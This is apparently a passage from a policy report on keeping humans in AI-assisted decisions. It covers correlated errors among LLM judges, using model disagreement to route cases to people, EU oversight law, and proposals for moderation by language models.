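*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much, because at that correlation even an enormous panel would be worth only about 2.6 independent judges.

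Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate judges' errors overlapped more, even when the judges came from different companies. The two estimates come from different models and tasks, so a company would have to measure the correlation for its own system.

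A second AI might be least useful for the confident errors that get past routing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 83 cases in which one AI judge had been confident and wrong. A panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. However, the cases were not a random sample of errors, and the human-written answer key may have been wrong in some of them, in which case the models were right to agree.

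### Making better use of AI disagreement

Taking a majority vote among models can be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 models had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions.

This suggests using disagreement between models to decide when to call a person, rather than to choose the answer. The best model was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%, so on most of the questions the best model got wrong, at least one other model was right. The drawback is that the 15 models will also disagree about many questions that the best one got right, and a person would have to review all of those too.

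A checker with different information is probably more useful than one with only a different opinion. An AI that searched a library catalogue could have found that books on the Chicago Sun-Times' summer list did not exist, even if the same model had invented them. One with a speech's transcript could check a quotation against it. Simple software, such as a warning for unusual figures in AP's earnings reports, can also help, and it doesn't share a language model's misconceptions.

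Hossain and colleagues recommend testing AI judges on a small set of trusted examples before relying on their votes. People usually have to supply those examples, so an organization that uses an AI checker needs fewer human reviewers but still needs some.

### What European law requires

The law requires some organizations to keep a person involved. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms must give users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, free of charge. Users can complain when a platform removes a post or leaves up one that somebody reported. The platform must put qualified staff in charge of these complaints and may not use automation alone to decide them.

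The word "solely" leaves room for nominal review. A moderator who has 20 seconds to confirm an AI's verdict on a complaint might satisfy the wording but catch almost no errors. The second reviewer may also know no more than the first if the person complaining cannot supply new information. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram broke the law, partly because their appeals did not let users explain themselves or provide evidence.

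Users who lose can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform normally pays the fees, and the body usually has 90 days to decide. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed.

As with YouTube's appeals, this doesn't mean that half of all moderation decisions are wrong. Some of these bodies also rule for the user by default if the platform doesn't hand over the disputed post. But the users had often already complained to the platform, so the rate raises doubts about how carefully platforms handle complaints. Platforms can also refuse to follow the bodies' decisions.

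The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers a wider range of organizations. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply to decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

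Under European regulators' guidance, human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the bank relies heavily on it, even though a bank employee formally decides.

The EU's AI Act gives more detail on how people should oversee a system, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, overrule the output and stop the system. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The high-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, but not moderating social media posts or writing news articles.

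These duties were to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act might not cover some of the worst benefit systems. It excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which probably describes most of Robodebt. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so in Europe a system like Robodebt would more likely be challenged under the GDPR than under the Act.

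A law can require human review, as Michigan's ban on unverified fraud findings does, but it can't make the reviewer effective. A rule requiring organizations to publish the results of random audits would be easier to check than one requiring "effective" oversight, because outsiders could see whether reviewers were catching errors.

### Proposals for moderation by language models

In July 2026, EFF published eight recommendations for platforms that moderate with AI and for the lawmakers who regulate them. It wants platforms to use automation to help human moderators rather than replace them, and to disclose when they use it. It also recommends regular audits, with particular attention to less widely spoken languages, vulnerable groups and conflict zones, and says companies that outsource moderation should audit their suppliers by the same standards.

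EFF proposes stricter rules for appeals than the Digital Services Act. It says users should be able to explain the context of a post, and human moderators should decide the appeal promptly. Under the Act, an AI could recommend a decision and a person could approve it.

EFF thinks lawmakers should not require automated moderation, either openly or in effect. For example, a law that punished platforms for leaving a bad post up for an hour would almost force them to let software decide, because staff can't judge every reported post that quickly. But EFF also doesn't want policymakers to dictate technical and design choices, so several of its safeguards might depend on companies adopting them voluntarily.

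The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* similarly calls for companies to keep evaluating how well automated moderation works for the users most at risk. The Board accepts that newer models may bring improvements, including better explanations and a more accurate reading of context, and it wants these benefits to reach users outside English-speaking and Western markets too.

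By October 2026 the Board was also receiving public comments on language models in moderation. CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, warns in its submission, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, that models may miss coded language. In one Instagram video, the number six million appeared next to a juice box emoji, which stood for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. CyberWell also thinks language models could free people to concentrate on such cases.

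Routing might not send that video to a person, since software that can't detect the code might classify a juice box as harmless with high confidence. A random audit would be unlikely to include the video. People from the targeted group would probably recognise the code at once, so platforms also need a way for them to report what the software missed to someone who can change its instructions.

### Losses that are hard to reverse

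All these designs assume capable reviewers are available. Utah can call on physicians who trained and worked long before the pilots began. But a publisher that dismissed its copy desk five years ago may no longer employ anyone who knows how to check a story, and it can't restore that knowledge by adding a review queue.

Routing might make this worse over time. New moderators used to learn on easy cases before moving to difficult ones, but under routing the software handles the easy ones. A partial remedy is to have reviewers decide some random cases before they see the software's answer. This would keep them in practice and provide an independent check on the software, but the organization would be paying people for work that the software could usually do.

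Design also does little about the harm an error causes before anyone corrects it. An independent body can take 90 days to decide that Instagram should not have closed a small business's account, and by then many of the business's customers may have gone elsewhere. Compensation helps, but claimants in Michigan who had lost their homes waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

The best protection is to delay the actions that are hardest to undo. YouTube did this in 2020, when it mostly withheld strikes until a person had reviewed the video. A benefit agency could keep paying a claimant while it investigates, or wait for a caseworker's approval before seizing wages. Some overpayments would then last longer, and the agency would not recover all of them.

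Utah's regulators similarly say they are less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The prescribing pilots have so far not covered emergency care or controlled drugs.

Some people never appeal, and restoring the old process may not bring them back. In Indiana, Medicaid enrolment seems to have stayed lower for years after local offices resumed making eligibility decisions.
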